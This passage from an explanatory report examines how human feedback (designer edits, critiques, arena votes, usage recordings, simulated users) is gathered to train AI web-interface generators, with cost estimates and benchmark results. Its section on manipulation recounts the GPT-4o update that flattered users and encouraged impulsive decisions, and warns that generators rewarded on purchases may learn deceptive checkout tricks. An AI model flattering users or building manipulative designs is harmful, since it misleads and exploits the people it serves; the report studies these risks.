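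*Leveraging Human Revisions for Improving Text-to-Layout Models* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this last idea at Google. Four professional designers edited simple screen layouts with no time limit, and the median edit took 503 seconds, more than twice as long as in Apple's study. The team trained one reward model to predict how far a layout was from the designer's finished version, and another on plain pairs from the same edits. They then measured how closely generated layouts resembled the designers' finished ones, with lower scores being better. The distance-based reward scored 68.8 and the pairs scored 72.4. But imitating the finished layouts without a reward model scored 68.9, and the pairs did slightly better than the distance-based reward on a second measure of similarity. The experiment is weak evidence that the size of an edit adds much, especially since the team did not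 report blind votes on the results.

### Written critiques

*UICrit* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predates Apple's study and is the largest of these efforts to collect designers' comments. The researchers hired seven designers, who worked full time for about two weeks and produced 3,059 critiques of 983 mobile screens. Each critique was supposed to state the standard a good design would meet, how the screen fell short, and how to fix the problem. For a checkout page, a designer might write that the total should stand out, that it is the same size as the delivery note, and that it should be larger and bolder. The designers also drew a box around the relevant area and rated the screen as a whole.

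At 40 hours a week, this comes to roughly 34 minutes a screen, compared with under 90 seconds in Apple's commenting task. The designers had more to do for each screen, including checking about six AI-written comments. They accepted only 13% of those comments, which came from Google's Gemini Pro Vision, now a very old model.

Duan and colleagues then gave Gemini eight examples from the dataset before asking it to criticise a new screen. Six design experts scored each comment as valid (1), partly valid (0.5) or invalid (0). Gemini's average score rose from 0.31 to 0.48, while designers' critiques averaged 0.75. The experts' agreement on these scores had a kappa of only 0.29, close to the 0.25 for choices between screens in *DesignPref*. The two kappas come from different tasks, but they give little reason to think that designers agree more when they put their opinions into words. Written critiques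 do at least show what designers disagree about.

The *UICrit* designers saw still images, and only two of their critiques concerned whether an app keeps users informed of what it is doing. *UXBench* (2026) covers critiques written after using a site in a browser. Using the site can reveal missing feedback, hidden consequences and poor ways to recover from an error. *UXBench* tests a critique by checking whether a repair based on it works, which Duan and colleagues did not try. Apple's designers also worked from single screens, so none of the four forms of feedback they gave would have caught these faults.

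### Learning from the words themselves

Apple's method turns comments into preference pairs, so the reward model is not trained on the words themselves. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares giving a single score to telling a baker that a cake is 4 out of 5 when the judge wanted more cherries. The baker would have to bake many more cakes to find that out. The alternative is to give the comment directly to a model that can act on it.

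*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) revises a design in a loop. A language model writes a first version, then a new candidate. An evaluator chooses the better of the two and explains why. The model then uses the best version so far and all the earlier explanations to write another candidate. The loop changes the design without changing the model's weights.

The team tried this on drawings in several styles, such as stained glass and retro arcade. After five rounds, the drawings usually beat those made from direct instructions. But GPT-5-mini was both the critic and the judge, so people might not have agreed with the results.

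A test on designing drug molecules is more informative, because a program calculated the final score. With full written feedback, the average score was 9.91. With feedback only on whether each molecule was better than the last, the average was 8.17, almost the same as the 8.13 with no feedback. Shuffling the explanations between molecules reduced the average to 7.81, so their content mattered. However, this feedback consisted largely of precise measurements from chemistry software, which are much easier to act on than a designer's remark that a page feels cluttered.

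Improving one checkout page in this way does not help with the next one. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses critiques to train the model itself. In one of its methods, the model writes an answer, reads a critique and writes a second answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce good second answers from the original request alone, without the critique. On a creative writing test scored from 1 to 10, this method reached 8.80, compared with 6.83 for training on scores alone and 8.25 for *Feedback Descent*.

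Creative writing is closer to design than chemistry is, but AI models both wrote the critiques and graded the stories. The critic was also about 30 times larger than the model being trained, so the model may have picked up some of the critic's ability along with its advice. Having designers write the critiques would be impractical at this scale, because every training attempt needs its own. AI critics of interfaces are still unreliable. Deng and colleagues found that the best of 12 models diagnosed faults in web pages completely correctly only 24.7% of the time. Designers' written critiques may therefore be most useful for training and testing AI critics.

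The table compares the four forms as Apple's team collected them.

| Form | Designer's time per pair | Judges agreed with the label | What it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 12 seconds | 49.2% | Which of two existing pages is better overall | The reason, the remedy, or a design the generator did not produce |
| Comments | About 1.45 minutes | 57.3% | Reasons, and broad faults such as a weak hierarchy | The exact change, which is left to the model that applies the comments |
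| Sketch | About 1.2 minutes | 63.6% | Specific faults and where they are | The exact appearance of the repaired page |
| Edit | 3.45 minutes | 76.1% | An exact repair, including one the generator would rarely produce | The reason for the change, or which of two good repairs is better |

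## Gathering preferences at scale: public votes and paid experts

The 21 designers in Apple's study produced 1,063 rankings, but a large developer may want hundreds of thousands. It can collect votes from the public, who judge without pay in return for trying out the models, or pay experts through firms that recruit and supervise them.

### From a request to a rating

An arena is a website where people compare outputs from AI models without knowing which model made which. WebDev Arena, one of the best-known arenas for web pages, opened in December 2024. Its owner, the company Arena (formerly LMArena), grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley.

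In *WebDev Arena*, Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a site where a visitor types a request, such as a simple chess game, and two models each write a web app. The visitor can try both apps before voting for one, calling a tie or marking both as bad. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes to give each model a rating. To keep the comparison fair, every model received the same instructions, including to put the whole app in one file and draw a grey box wherever a picture would go. A voter comparing two shops might therefore not have seen any photographs of the products.

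In November 2025 the company announced Code Arena, which covers planning, building and debugging as well as the finished app, according to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches Code Arena for full cycle AI model evaluation*. WebDev became one of its leaderboards, with a new vote count. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) had 66,698 votes and 31 models on 16 December. By 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) listed 391,241 votes and 90 models, an increase of about 1,750 votes a day. Sacra, an investment research firm, gives a later count of roughly 492,000 votes and 106 models, dated only to mid-2026. At the same pace, the total would have reached that level in mid-August.

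Design Arena, a start-up that launched in 2025, covers websites, apps, games, logos and more. Each request goes to four randomly selected models, and the user ranks the results from first to fourth through pairwise choices. A full ranking of four gives six pairwise comparisons, so one session can yield much more data than a single vote. Sacra reports about 5.3 million users in August 2026. On 20 November, Design Arena's combined leaderboard for models working as agents had 369,458 votes, according to the copy that Rozier (2026) published in *Web design*.

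On that leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 had won 68.9% of its comparisons and Claude Fable 5.2 had won 68.8%, but their ratings were 1,442 and 1,363. The rating formula gives more credit for beating strong opponents, so Opus had presumably faced harder ones. On the usual Elo scale, a 79-point lead means that Opus would win about 61% of direct comparisons with Fable.

Design Arena treats a model's score as preliminary, typically until the model has been through 200 comparisons. For evenly matched models, 200 votes give a margin of error of about 48 points either way. The leader on the WebDev board in December 2025 had 3,592 votes and a margin of error of 13 points.

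An arena can rate models quite accurately from unreliable votes because it averages thousands of them. A reward model has to learn from the individual votes. Each request normally produces a new pair of apps, and only the person who made the request votes on it, so each pair gets a single label. The reward model can average out some of the noise across similar pairs, but it needs a lot of them. Votes that produce a precise leaderboard therefore may not make good training data.

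### Who votes, and on what

Anyone can vote in these arenas. *LMArena* (Zhang, 2025) lists researchers, students, software developers and machine-learning engineers among the company's users. People who seek out a site for comparing AI models probably know more about software than the customers of an ordinary online shop, and less about design than a professional designer. Design Arena's founder, posting as grace77, said in *Launch HN* that the site uses captchas and other protections to keep out bots. These protections can't show whether the human voters resemble the people who will use the page.

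Half of the requests in WebDev Arena's early data were 11 tokens or fewer, roughly eight words. Website design was the largest category at 15.3%, followed by games at 12.1% and clones of existing products at 11.6%. Many visitors clicked a sample request on the home page instead of writing their own. The five most common requests, which included a copy of WhatsApp and a game of chess, came up about 16,000 times in 103,096 votes.

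When Vichare and colleagues removed duplicates, only 61,473 votes were left, but the order of the models barely changed. The repetition matters more for training, because a reward model would learn little about checkout pages from thousands of opinions on WhatsApp clones. One of an arena's main strengths is that people who write their own requests know what they wanted, whereas hired raters have to guess. Sample requests lose this advantage, because someone who clicks on one may not have wanted anything in particular.

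### What a vote can capture

A voter comparing two checkout pages can see whether the layout looks finished and can try the main buttons, but few are likely to check what happens when something goes wrong. Voters also have no reason to care whether the shop is trustworthy, because they aren't spending any money.

Many early votes partly reflected whether the app worked at all. Voters marked both apps as bad 18% of the time, and Vichare and colleagues found that the causes often included missing software packages and code that failed to compile. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, the arena shows apps to voters even when they contain errors. A program could have caught many of these failures without human voters. As models make fewer basic mistakes, more of the votes should reflect design. The "both bad" option will still be useful because it records that neither app was good enough,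 which an ordinary preference pair does not.

Ratings also depend on how well a model works within the arena's technical rules. In four comparisons between two versions of the same model, the version that did not have to deliver its code in a fixed format scored 13 to 89 points higher than the one that did. The largest gap is uncertain because the unrestricted version received only 405 votes.

In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) ran a stricter comparison. They invited 194 designers, developers and researchers to compare websites that ten AI tools had made from realistic client briefs of 150 to 180 words. Participants had to view each page in full before voting for the one they would be more likely to deliver to a client. The question was meant to draw on professional standards as well as personal taste. But unpaid experts have limited time. The team asked each participant for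 60 votes and received an average of 21, for a total of 4,075.

These rules should produce more careful judgements of visual design, which is all *UI-Bench* is meant to measure. Jung and colleagues note that expert taste is only moderately correlated with what appeals to ordinary users, who may respond more to novelty or a familiar brand. A shop that wants people to complete their purchases has good reason to care about those responses, and expert ratings can't replace them.

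Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) uses 4,311 blind votes by 68 professional designers on 33 client briefs. Its results can be roughly compared with the public votes in Design Arena's combined leaderboard from that November. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 were among the top four entries in both, but GPT-6 Astra came second with the public and eighth with the professionals. Expertise may explain the difference, but Design Arena's leaderboard also includes games and apps, and the models may have run with different settings. Having both groups vote on the same pairs would be a much better test.

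### Private testing and its effect on ratings

The main criticism of arenas is about Chatbot Arena, the company's original arena for text, which uses the same rating method as WebDev Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million comparisons and 243 models, and found that some developers privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models in the arena.

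Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because one will score higher by chance. The paper includes a simulation in which the gain exceeds 100 points. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

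A rough calculation supports the smaller figure when each version has many votes. Suppose that 27 equally good versions each had a 13-point margin of error, as the WebDev leader did in December 2025. The luckiest would score about 13 points too high on average. With only 200 votes each, it would score about 50 points too high. The second-placed model was 33 points behind the leader, so an extra 13 points would not have put it first, but they could have changed the order of some models in second to fifth place, which were within 20 points of one another.

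New votes remove the effect of luck, but not any real advantage the chosen version has. Arena considers this a benefit, since testing helps developers find their best models. But picking one of 27 versions by arena voters' preferences is a simple way of optimising a model for those voters, and it helps other users only as far as they want the same things.

Arena also said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three versions at a time.

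Their findings about access to data matter more for training. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that an AI model, not people, judges ArenaHard. So the experiment is good evidence that arena data helps a model with arena-style requests, but it does not show how many more human votes the model would win.

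### Selling to the companies they rank

Arenas have become substantial businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, eight months after it launched a paid evaluation service for AI laboratories and other companies. Sacra estimates that Design Arena, with roughly ten employees, reached $60 million in July. Most of that revenue comes from a few laboratories, which pay for private tests and preference data. Sacra warns that commercial relationships with the companies being ranked could undermine trust in the rankings.

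A conflict of interest is not evidence of favouritism, and the published criticism of Arena's sampling and private testing does not establish that anyone paid for a better rank. But running an arena involves many decisions that can shift ratings. In May 2026, for example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena corrected for both biases in four of its arenas. Such corrections should make ratings more accurate, but outsiders need access to the votes to check whether Arena applies them fairly. Arena publishes some of its data, so outsiders can do part of that checking.

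### Paid experts

Most public information about the market for expert feedback comes from firms that sell that feedback. They have an interest in presenting expertise as scarce and their own checks as strict.

Surge supplies human feedback to leading AI laboratories. In Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*, Nick Heiner, Surge's head of reinforcement learning environments, says the firm can have one group of experts do the original work and another review it. The firm may also check the reviewers and demote those who review badly. Heiner says the outcome depends on the taste of the staff as well as the experts, since staff choose the experts, write the instructions and decide whose choices count for more. This kind of review can catch careless work, but it could also weed out designers who simply disagree with the reviewers.

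Taste Labs, which has raised $18.5 million, tries to separate mistakes from differences in taste. In *Ending AI Slop*, its founder, Castello Branco (2026), says the firm works with over a thousand experts, checks their qualifications and selects them to cover different styles. If two designers disagree about whether elements on a page are aligned, the firm looks for a mistake, but it keeps both opinions if they disagree about style. It also wants experts to give specific reasons and link each comment to the relevant code, so that a model doesn't have to infer which part of the page the comment refers to.

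The distinction makes sense, since the disagreements in *DesignPref* seemed to come at least partly from taste. But it may be hard to apply, because designers in Zhu and colleagues' study often disagreed even about whether the requested text appeared correctly.

Castello Branco recommends buying fewer, better judgements instead of many noisy ones. Her company sells such judgements, and she gives no measured comparison of the two approaches. She acknowledges that her company's work with the leading laboratories does not always provide enough feedback to identify how a particular batch of data affected a model.

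Ben Huffman, chief executive of Contra, which connects laboratories with freelance designers, told Fast Company that creatives at the high end of their fields can earn about $50 to $250 an hour for this work. The range may be optimistic, since Huffman wants to recruit such people. Mercor, another supplier, charges laboratories $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs to grade outputs, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. The experts presumably receive less than the laboratories pay.

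### The cost of 100,000 judgements

The table shows the cost of 100,000 judgements at the $15.55 an hour that *DesignPref* paid its designers, and at both ends of Huffman's range. The costs for rankings and edits are based on how long each took in Apple's study. For the middle row, the assumed time is 76 seconds for someone to use a site while software records what they do.

| Type of judgement | Time for each | Hours for 100,000 | At $15.55 an hour | At $50 an hour | At $250 an hour |
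|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two pages | 12.5 seconds | About 350 | $5,400 | $17,400 | $86,800 |
| Recorded use of a site | 76 seconds | About 2,100 | $32,800 | $105,600 | $527,800 |
| Editing a page | 3.45 minutes | 5,750 | $89,400 | $287,500 | $1,437,500 |

These figures cover only wages. A developer would also pay for recruitment, review and the supplier's profit. The figures are also based on people working without pausing. Apple's designers ranked a pair every 12 seconds for about ten minutes, but few people could keep up that pace all day.

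Collecting five votes on each pair would take about 1,740 hours and cost $27,000 at the lowest rate or $434,000 at the highest, but the labels would more often match the choice most designers would make. Edits need checking too, since the judges in Apple's study disagreed with about a quarter of them. Having three other designers compare each edited page with its original would add about 1,040 hours to the 5,750 hours.

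Producing the pages can cost more than judging them. In Rozier's table, each output by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.58 and took 14.3 minutes on average. At that price, 100,000 pairs would cost $516,000, about six times as much as quick rankings by designers paid $250 an hour. Ranking four outputs at a time, as Design Arena's users do, would reduce this to about $172,000, because four outputs make six pairs. The extra cost is lower still for a developer training its own generator, since training produces many of the pages anyway. Collecting public votes still costs money, though, and Sacra says that running the models accounts for most of Design Arena's costs.

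If people scored every output directly, 100,000 judgements would cover only 6,250 requests, with 16 versions of the page per request and one judgement per version. That is too few for training, so a reward model still has to do most of the scoring. The judgements it learns from also go out of date. As the generator improves, it stops making some of the old mistakes and starts making new ones, and labels on earlier checkout pages contain little information about the new ones.

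If a developer collected 100,000 new pairs each quarter, with five votes on each, the rankings would take about 6,900 hours a year and cost between $108,000 and $1.7 million. Collecting 100,000 edits each quarter would take 23,000 hours and cost between $358,000 and $5.8 million. Large laboratories can afford this, given what they already pay the arenas, but a university group probably can't.

Time may be a tighter constraint than money. Twenty designers working full time could rank each of 100,000 pairs once in about two days, but editing 100,000 pages would take them seven weeks. New models appear more often than that; Arena added some to its WebDev leaderboard on at least ten days in September 2026. A larger team would finish sooner, but the developer would first have to find more good designers and check their work.

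## Learning from people as they use an interface

Designers and arena voters give opinions about an interface, but how people use it is also evidence of how well it works. A customer who types a postcode three times and then leaves a checkout page has probably run into a fault, whether or not they could describe it.

### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot shows only one state of a page, so a generator can make that state look good and get the others wrong. *WebRISE*, a benchmark of 442 web-building tasks, scores appearance separately from whether each action leads to the right next state. Working from Markdown specifications, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 80.8 for appearance and 15.5 for state changes. The strongest of the 14 models got only 65.6% of the state changes right.

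A page that works can still be hard to use. The simplest evidence is whether people complete a task, but it doesn't distinguish someone who pays in 20 seconds from someone who takes four minutes and gets frustrated. A recording shows where people hesitated, went back or clicked on something that wasn't a button, but a person or a model then has to work out why.

A/B tests measure how a design affects real users' decisions. An online shop, for example, sends customers at random to one of two versions of a page and compares how many buy. Detecting a small effect takes many customers. If 60% of people who reach the checkout complete their purchase, a shop needs about 38,000 customers on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 61%. Scoring 16 versions of one page this way would take about 600,000 customers. The tests also expose some of those customers to the worse page. Li,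 Malik and colleagues (2026), of the e-commerce company Shopify, note in *SimGym* that this exposure makes merchants favour small, safe changes over bold redesigns.

Long-term behaviour, such as refunds, complaints and return visits, comes closest to showing whether customers were glad they used the page. A shop can compare it between the same two groups, but only after weeks or months.

### RELIEF: turning a recording into a training example

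In October 2026, Li, Ge and colleagues published RELIEF, a method for training generators on evidence from use, in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*. They had two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling-Small, build 100 websites each, modelled on real ones. They told the models to include plausible alternatives to whatever a user would be looking for, so that nobody could succeed just by clicking the first result.

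Twenty-four people then visited 15 sites each and attempted one task per site while a browser extension recorded the screen. Afterwards they watched their recordings and wrote down the problems they had run into. The team kept 355 of the 360 recordings, about seven and a half hours in total, and 341 written comments. It offered each participant a $15 gift card, or about a dollar per recording. The participants were 19 to 31 years old and 20 of them had some experience of web design, so they probably coped with confusing pages better than an ordinary shop's customers would.

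The written comments were one of four sources of critiques. The other three were AI systems. Gemini 3.8 watched the recordings and listed 585 usability problems, citing the moments that showed them. A computer-use agent attempted 355 tasks itself and produced 544 critiques. A coding agent read the sites' source code without running it and reported 2,979 problems, about 15 per site.

People's written comments and the model's critiques of their recordings differed in focus. About 20% of the comments concerned the cart and checkout, compared with 9% of the critiques. Some doubts may not be visible on the screen. A customer who wonders whether the total includes delivery might pause for a second and carry on.

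A coding agent repaired each site four times, once for each source. A repair can't serve directly as a training example, because it starts from a finished site and the generator has to start from a request. RELIEF therefore rewrites the history of the original site:

1. It replays the steps in which the generator built the site and saves a copy of the code after every step that wrote to a file.
2. It compares the original site with the repaired one and traces each changed line to the step that last wrote it. Programmers do the same with a tool called git blame to find out who last edited a line.
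3. It edits that step so that it writes the repaired code in the first place. If the repair added a new file, RELIEF inserts the step that creates it before the file's first use.
4. It replays the new history to check that it produces the repaired site.

Suppose that in step 12 the generator put the checkout page's error message at the top, where a customer never looked, and the repair moved it next to the postcode field. In the rewritten history, step 12 puts the message next to the field from the start. The generator then learns to imitate this history, without a reward model. One weakness is that RELIEF keeps the generator's original reasoning, which may still include a plan to put the message at the top.

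### What training on use achieved

The team first checked the repairs by having an agent attempt 100 tasks on the original and repaired sites. It then trained a separate copy of each model on each source of critiques, had every copy build 14 new sites, and tested those sites with 184 tasks.

| Source of critiques | Tasks completed on repaired sites, of 100 (Inkling / Qwen) | Tasks completed on the trained models' new sites, of 184 (Inkling / Qwen) |
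|---|---|---|
| None (original sites and models) | 81 / 94 | 145 / 154 |
| Recordings of people | 85 / 94 | 156 / 167 |
| Computer-use agent | 86 / 95 | 152 / 165 |
| People's written comments | 83 / 93 | 139 / 159 |
| Reading the code | 86 / 97 | 132 / 153 |

Training on recordings gave the best result for both models, with 11 more completed tasks for Inkling and 13 more for Qwen. These gains are less certain than they look because the tasks were spread over only 14 sites, about 13 to a site, and each model built each site once (with retries if the code failed basic checks). One badly broken site could make a model fail about as many tasks as it gained from training. Oddly, Qwen gained this much from training on its repaired sites even though they supported no more tasks than the originals. The repairs may have improved things that the agent's count didn't measure, or part of the gain may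 have been luck.

Critiques from reading code led to the best repairs of existing sites but were the worst training data, although the harm was clear only for Inkling. Many of the 15 or so problems per site may have been ones no user would meet. The repairs were also much larger, which probably left more contradictions between the rewritten code and the old reasoning. The team did not equalise the number of critiques, so the effects of their source and quantity are hard to separate.

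Gemini also made all the repairs, so the trained models might have picked up some of its skill. The results from reading code are evidence against this, because Gemini both found and fixed those problems without anyone using the site, and neither model improved. Something about observing use seems to have helped. It is much less clear whether the user had to be a person, because results with the computer-use agent's critiques were within four tasks of those with the recordings for Inkling and within two for Qwen.

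Six people also compared sites from versions of each model and chose the site that better supported a given task. Qwen had an Elo rating of 1,014 after training on recordings, against 1,007 for the original model. Inkling had 1,023 after the same training, against 997 for the original. These differences nominally mean that the trained models would win 51% and 54% of direct comparisons with the originals. The confidence intervals overlap, so this test does not establish that people prefer either trained model.

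The rating method also keeps scores close to their starting value. Every version began at 1,000, gained only 2 points for beating an equally rated opponent, and took part in just 80 comparisons. A version that won three-quarters of them would have finished at about 1,060, although that win rate normally corresponds to a lead of about 190 points. Judging by the ratings, the Inkling trained on recordings won roughly 59% of its comparisons with the other four versions, counting ties as half, and the original Inkling won about 49%. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points, so the real preference could be substantial or absent.

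### Simulated users

*UXAgent* (2025) sends thousands of simulated users with different personas through a website so that researchers can improve a usability study before they recruit anyone. It is not meant to replace human participants. Five user-experience researchers who tried the system praised the idea but had concerns about using such agents in their field.

Training a generator requires scores, and untrained agents are poor at giving them. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Tong and colleagues built 879 copies of well-known websites. They had a coding agent add faults to many of them, such as removing feedback after a click or making an action impossible to undo, which produced 1,707 faulty versions. Three of the researchers checked a sample without knowing which sites had faults. In 75% of cases, all three agreed that the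 faulty version was less usable, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

The agents explored each site for up to 50 steps and then scored its usability from 0 to 100. Nobody knew the correct scores, so the training only required a minimum gap between a site and its faulty version. The best agent's accuracy at separating the two rose from about 0.38 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect (measured by the area under the precision–recall curve). It reached 0.61 on designers' choices between sites without added faults. Training also raised the score for the agent's written critiques of the copied sites from 0.44 to 0.62, where 1 means every point was valid, but the score on real sites rose only from 0.37 to 0.39.

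Some of the problems the agents reported came from their own limitations. They took at least five seconds per step, which sometimes made them miss what they were trying to click, and they reported this as a fault in the site. On real sites, they also reported login checks as usability faults. A generator trained on these scores might learn to build a checkout page that suits a slow agent, with few steps and no security checks. The delay also makes scoring slow, since a full 50-step visit takes about four minutes and a training request may need 16 visits.

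Another approach is to ask a model to predict what people will do. *WiserUI-Bench* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of designs that had already been compared in live use, so the winner of each pair is known. A model is given both designs and picks the one more likely to lead users to the intended action. It answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 got both answers right for 31% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 for 26%. GPT-5 was right 90% of the time when the winner came second and 34% when it came first, which means it usually chose the second design. Both models are now several releases old.

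Bougie and colleagues trained a model on people's answers and explanations of why each person chose one option over the others. They report that it was right 74% of the time on average, and right in both orders on 44% of pairs. The 44% is inconsistent with the model's accuracy in each order, which was 62.1% with the winner first and 86.4% with the winner second. At those rates, it must have been right in both orders on at least 48.5% of pairs. The average still suggests a real improvement over untrained models.

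Simulating a population of customers has given better results, at least on the tests researchers selected. *SimGym* bases its simulated shoppers on records of how each shop's real visitors browse, then sends 600 of them through two versions of the shop in a live browser. Across 50 shops that had changed their visual theme, its predictions of whether more or fewer people would add something to their cart were right 77% of the time (confidence interval 66% to 87%). Accuracy was no better than chance (51%) when the simulated shoppers knew only which product to look for. When they had no memory of what they had already done, many repeated the same actions, and accuracy fell to 42%.

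In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used personas based on real shopping behaviour to predict the results of 40 live A/B tests. When the simulated customers saw both versions and rated each from 1 to 10, they predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 75% of tests on clicks and 80% of tests on subscriptions. When they saw one version at a time, they were right only 40% to 45% of the time. Having to show versions together is awkward for training, because comparing every pair of 16 checkout pages would take 120 comparisons for each simulated customer.

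Hut and Masoero (2026), also at Amazon, are more sceptical in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* Their simulator correctly predicted the direction of 67 marketing tests 70% of the time. But always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulator tended to predict improvements. The real results were also so noisy that two runs of the same test would agree on the direction only 69% of the time. Under the simple model used earlier for designers, even a forecaster who knew the true direction of every effect would match only about 81% of the results. The simulator's score falls between no skill and a good deal of it, and Hut and Masoero conclude that it isn't clear evidence of either. Benomar and colleagues excluded tests with unclear outcomes, which probably explains part of their better result.

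Hut and Masoero also found that simulated customers predicted much larger effects than real customers showed, perhaps because a model asked to choose fully processes a banner that most customers barely glance at. Adjusting the predictions with data on the same customers' earlier behaviour removed most of this error in the 16 tests where they tried it. For ranking attempts at the same request, the direction of the effect matters more than its size, and it remains in doubt whether simulated customers predict the direction correctly.

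### When behaviour rewards manipulation

Even a perfect prediction of what customers will do would be a risky training signal. A generator rewarded for completed purchases will learn whatever increases them, including tricks. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) defines dark patterns as designs that deceive or manipulate people into doing something that benefits the design's owner. One of its examples is a shop that adds a service to the customer's cart in the hope that they will pay for it without noticing.

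A checkout page that hides an extra charge would pass most of the tests in this section. The customer completes the purchase, a live comparison shows higher revenue, and a recording shows no hesitation because the customer never saw the charge. Only later evidence, such as refund requests, would count against the design. The papers on *SimGym* and RELIEF both warn that optimising interfaces based on behaviour could encourage manipulative designs, though neither measured whether it did.

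The best-documented failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

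The live comparison did not catch the problem because the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a launch over such concerns even when live comparisons look good.

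People may not notice flattery even when they are looking for it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) treats excessive flattery as a conversational dark pattern. Flattery was among several patterns that only 44% to 56% of participants recognised when asked to judge how manipulative a response was. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not solve this, because raters would miss the same things.

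In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A shop could similarly treat refunds and complaints as evidence against a checkout page. Such evidence could help a developer choose between a few finished interface generators, or show that an earlier signal was misleading.

Developers can also look for deceptive designs directly. *Deception at Scale* (2025) checked about 1,000 shop components written by AI models. Some of the models' instructions favoured the business, starting with "Maximize sales and revenue", and others favoured the user. Each model wrote every component six times under each set of instructions, to capture the variety of its designs. Developers could run the same test on a generator before and after training it on customers' behaviour, to see whether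 the training made its designs more deceptive.

A program can catch some simple tricks during training. It can check whether the cart contains anything the customer didn't add, whether optional extras are already ticked, and whether the final price matches the one on the product page. A page that failed could score zero no matter how many purchases it produced, just as pages that don't build already score zero in several training systems. Misleading wording and false urgency are harder to define in code, so a person or an AI judge would still have to look for them.

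## Training a reward model on designers' choices

To train generators in Apple's study, Wu and colleagues needed a reward model that could score about 400,000 pages, but designers had given them fewer than 1,500 preference pairs, most of them rankings. That is probably too few to train a model from scratch to recognize a well-designed screen, so the team started with UIClip, which they had already used to filter the pages shown to the designers.

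### What UIClip learned from damaged web pages

UIClip is a version of CLIP, the model that compared screenshots with descriptions in the *UICoder* project. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of 512 numbers, then multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results to get a score. Training on captioned pictures makes the score high when the text fits the image. UIClip adds the words "well-designed" to the description, so a screenshot should score highly only if it fits the description and looks good.

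To teach UIClip to tell good design from bad, its developers deliberately damaged web pages. A program visited nearly 300,000 pages, took a screenshot of each, then altered the page's code and took more. It could swap colours or text sizes, reduce the contrast between text and background, disturb the spacing, strip out images and styling, or rearrange the layout, with up to three changes at once. On a checkout page, for example, the total might turn pale grey on white while the gaps between the address fields became uneven. This produced 2.3 million screenshots, and nobody had to label them, because the original page is nearly always better than the damaged one.

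According to *UIClip*, the model picked the original 87.1% of the time on pages it had not seen. Unmodified CLIP did the worst of the models tested. It associated some kinds of damage, such as dark backgrounds that made text unreadable, with better design.

UIClip was much less accurate at predicting designers' choices between two separate designs. It was right 67.65% of the time for AI-written screens and 57.89% for screens from real apps. These percentages imply 68 pairs of AI-written screens and 133 pairs from real apps, with margins of error of about 11 and 8 points. The gap between the two results could therefore be due to chance, but both are clearly below 87.1%. UIClip had learned to recognise damage, but professionally designed apps rarely have glaring faults, so a choice between them depends more on taste and on what the screen is for.

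Its developers also trained a version on 618 pairs that designers had rated. The ratings made practically no difference: overall accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.9%, or five fewer correct answers out of 402. Apple's team used a version trained without the ratings, so that any effect of designers' opinions would come from its own data.

UIClip remains fairly competitive at assessing still images. When Bougie and colleagues reused its test data in 2026, general vision models without extra training still scored close to chance, and the team's newer model was only modestly more accurate than the best version of UIClip.

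### From preference pairs to a trained generator

Apple's procedure had six steps:

1. A program opened each page's code in a browser and took a screenshot. An image generator supplied placeholder pictures based on the text descriptions in the code.
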